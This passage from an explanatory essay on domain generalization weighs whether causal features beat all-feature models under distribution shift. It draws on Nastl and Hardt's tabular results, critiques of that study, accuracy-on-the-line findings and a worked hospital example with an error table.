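Extra columns help in a new environment only if their relation to the target has not changed too much. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that this relation usually had not changed too much. Anti-causal features improved accuracy in the new environments, so symptoms and other effects of the target were still informative. In artificial data, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in the new environment only after a strong shift, as in the running example, where C beats (C + S)/2 only after a large change in a.

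Mild shifts do not fully explain why causal models lost as much accuracy as the others. The new environments may also have contained more people whose outcomes are hard to predict, as in the example where fewer patients were exposed. This would lower accuracy even if P(Y given causes) were the same everywhere. Unrecorded causes are another likely reason. For instance, the effect of education on income depends on the local labour market, which these tables may not record.

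Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, compared the relation between each feature and the target across environments in three of the tasks. The relation changed the most for many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task and age in a task about public health insurance. It hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or the data lack important causes.

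Missing causes seem the better explanation. A person's income cannot affect where they were born, and birthplace can affect income in ways that differ from state to state. Nastl and Hardt also found that their results held when they assumed that any one feature was misclassified, although this does not rule out several misclassifications at once.

Machlanski and colleagues criticise the study for not checking whether features were stable before classifying them as causal. That check would make the experiment less informative, because if only stable features could count as causal, causal features would predict well in new environments almost by definition, and no dataset could show otherwise.

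Their own demonstration has a related problem. They generated data from the equation y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise, treating x as the causal feature and r as a list of non-causal ones. They trained with s = 1 and tested with s = −1. The model that used only x did better in this test than the model that used all the features, but it did worse when s = 1 in both training and testing. But if the equation describes how y arises, r is also a cause of y, and changing s changes the mechanism that produces y. The experiment therefore shows that stable features are useful, whether or not they are causes.

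The theoretical paper *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why pooled training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not identify the invariant features, and even when they do, those features may predict the target only weakly. Both reasons apply to Nastl and Hardt's tabular data. Their experiments are strong evidence that selecting causes by hand is a poor way to raise accuracy on such data, but they do not show that the models trained on every column had learned causal mechanisms.

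### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on image datasets that included satellite pictures, wildlife photographs, and new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models that were more accurate in the old environment were also more accurate in the new one. The correlation was strong and held across different kinds of network, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker in a few cases, including some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and a medical dataset of tissue images. The finding seemed to show that spurious signals rarely matter in practice, because if models often gained accuracy by using signals that later misled them, we would expect the most accurate models in the old environment to do badly in the new one.

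Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that the pattern comes from the choice of test environments. A test can reveal reliance on a spurious signal only if the signal's relation to the target changes so much that a model relying on it does worse in the new environment than a model that ignores it. If the relation only weakens a little, the signal still helps, and accuracy in the new environment rises with accuracy in the original one.

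The running example shows both patterns. The table compares three predictors trained at the hospital with a = 1, each with weights on C and S that add up to 1. In the last column, 90% of the new patients come from a hospital with a = 0.8 and 10% from one with a = −1.

| Weight on S | Error at old hospital | Error if a = 0.8 | Error if a = −1 | Error on mixed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
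| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.88 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3.50 | 0.91 |

At the hospital with a = 0.8, the predictors rank in the same order as at the old hospital, and the one that relies most on S looks best. At the hospital with a = −1, the ranking reverses. Only the second hospital meets the condition for an informative test.

The more a predictor relies on S, the less a has to fall before using S becomes harmful. With a weight of 0.5 on S, this happens once a drops below 0.38. With a weight of 0.25, the threshold is 0.21, and it approaches zero as the weight does. A test can therefore catch slight reliance on S only if the correlation reverses. Machlanski and colleagues mention a condition of this kind, called spurious correlation reversal, from earlier work by Salaudeen and others. Few spurious signals in real data are likely to meet it.

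A low average error can also hide large errors on some patients. In the last column of the table, both predictors that use S have a lower average error than C, although they do much worse than C on one patient in ten. Another paper that Salaudeen co-wrote, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), reports that this happens in widely used benchmarks. The researchers developed a method to search a test set for groups of examples on which models that were more accurate in the old environment are less accurate in the new one. They found such groups, which sometimes made up more than half of the test set. A search like this could find some groups by chance, but the examples in each group also had recognisable content in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

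This reply weakens the inference from accuracy on the line to the absence of spurious signals, but it does not show that such signals cause serious failures wherever models are deployed. For example, a test at a = −1 would reject the predictor (C + S)/2 even if none of the hospitals that will use it score patients that way.

### Tests that target the suspected signal

Environments that researchers create by intervening are more likely to meet the condition, because an intervention on a spurious signal can break its link with the target altogether. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example about smoking and lung cancer. A model that used all the features, including a collider, slightly outperformed a causally restricted model on data from a second observational study, but the restricted model did better on data from a randomised trial.

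*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) reports a similar result from experiments on genes. The researchers selected cases in which experimenters had altered a gene that was strongly correlated with the target gene but did not cause its activity. In these cases, a predictor restricted to an invariant subset of genes made less severe mistakes than one trained on the pooled data. When the altered gene was a cause of the target's activity, the input genes still predicted well. This is the success on real data that Nastl and Hardt asked for, although the researchers chose the cases because the shift was the kind the theory describes.

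Researchers often cannot intervene but have a few labelled examples from the new environment. Kostin and colleagues analyse how much these examples help someone with partial causal knowledge. In their example, a doctor wants to predict skin cancer in a new group of patients from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different on different skin tones, so the doctor rules it out. The doctor does not know whether the other symptom has changed. That leaves a predictor that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. The old data are plentiful enough to fit both, so the doctor uses the new patients' data only to choose between them.

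For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new examples needed for this choice is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors in the new environment. In the running example, the candidates are C and (C + S)/2. Their errors differ by 2.5 at a hospital where a = −1, by 0.5 where a = 2, and by 0.125 where a = 0.5. The choice would therefore take about four times as many labelled patients at a = 0.5 as at a = 2, and about a fifth as many at a = −1. Simply comparing the candidates' average errors can take many more examples, in general a number proportional to 1/Δ².

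With too few examples, no method can reliably choose the right candidate, but a wrong choice then makes little difference because the candidates are almost equally good. Causal knowledge is therefore most valuable after large shifts, when the wrong candidate would do the most harm and a small sample is enough to identify it.

The choice applies only to the environment that supplied the examples, and the next hospital may need a different predictor.
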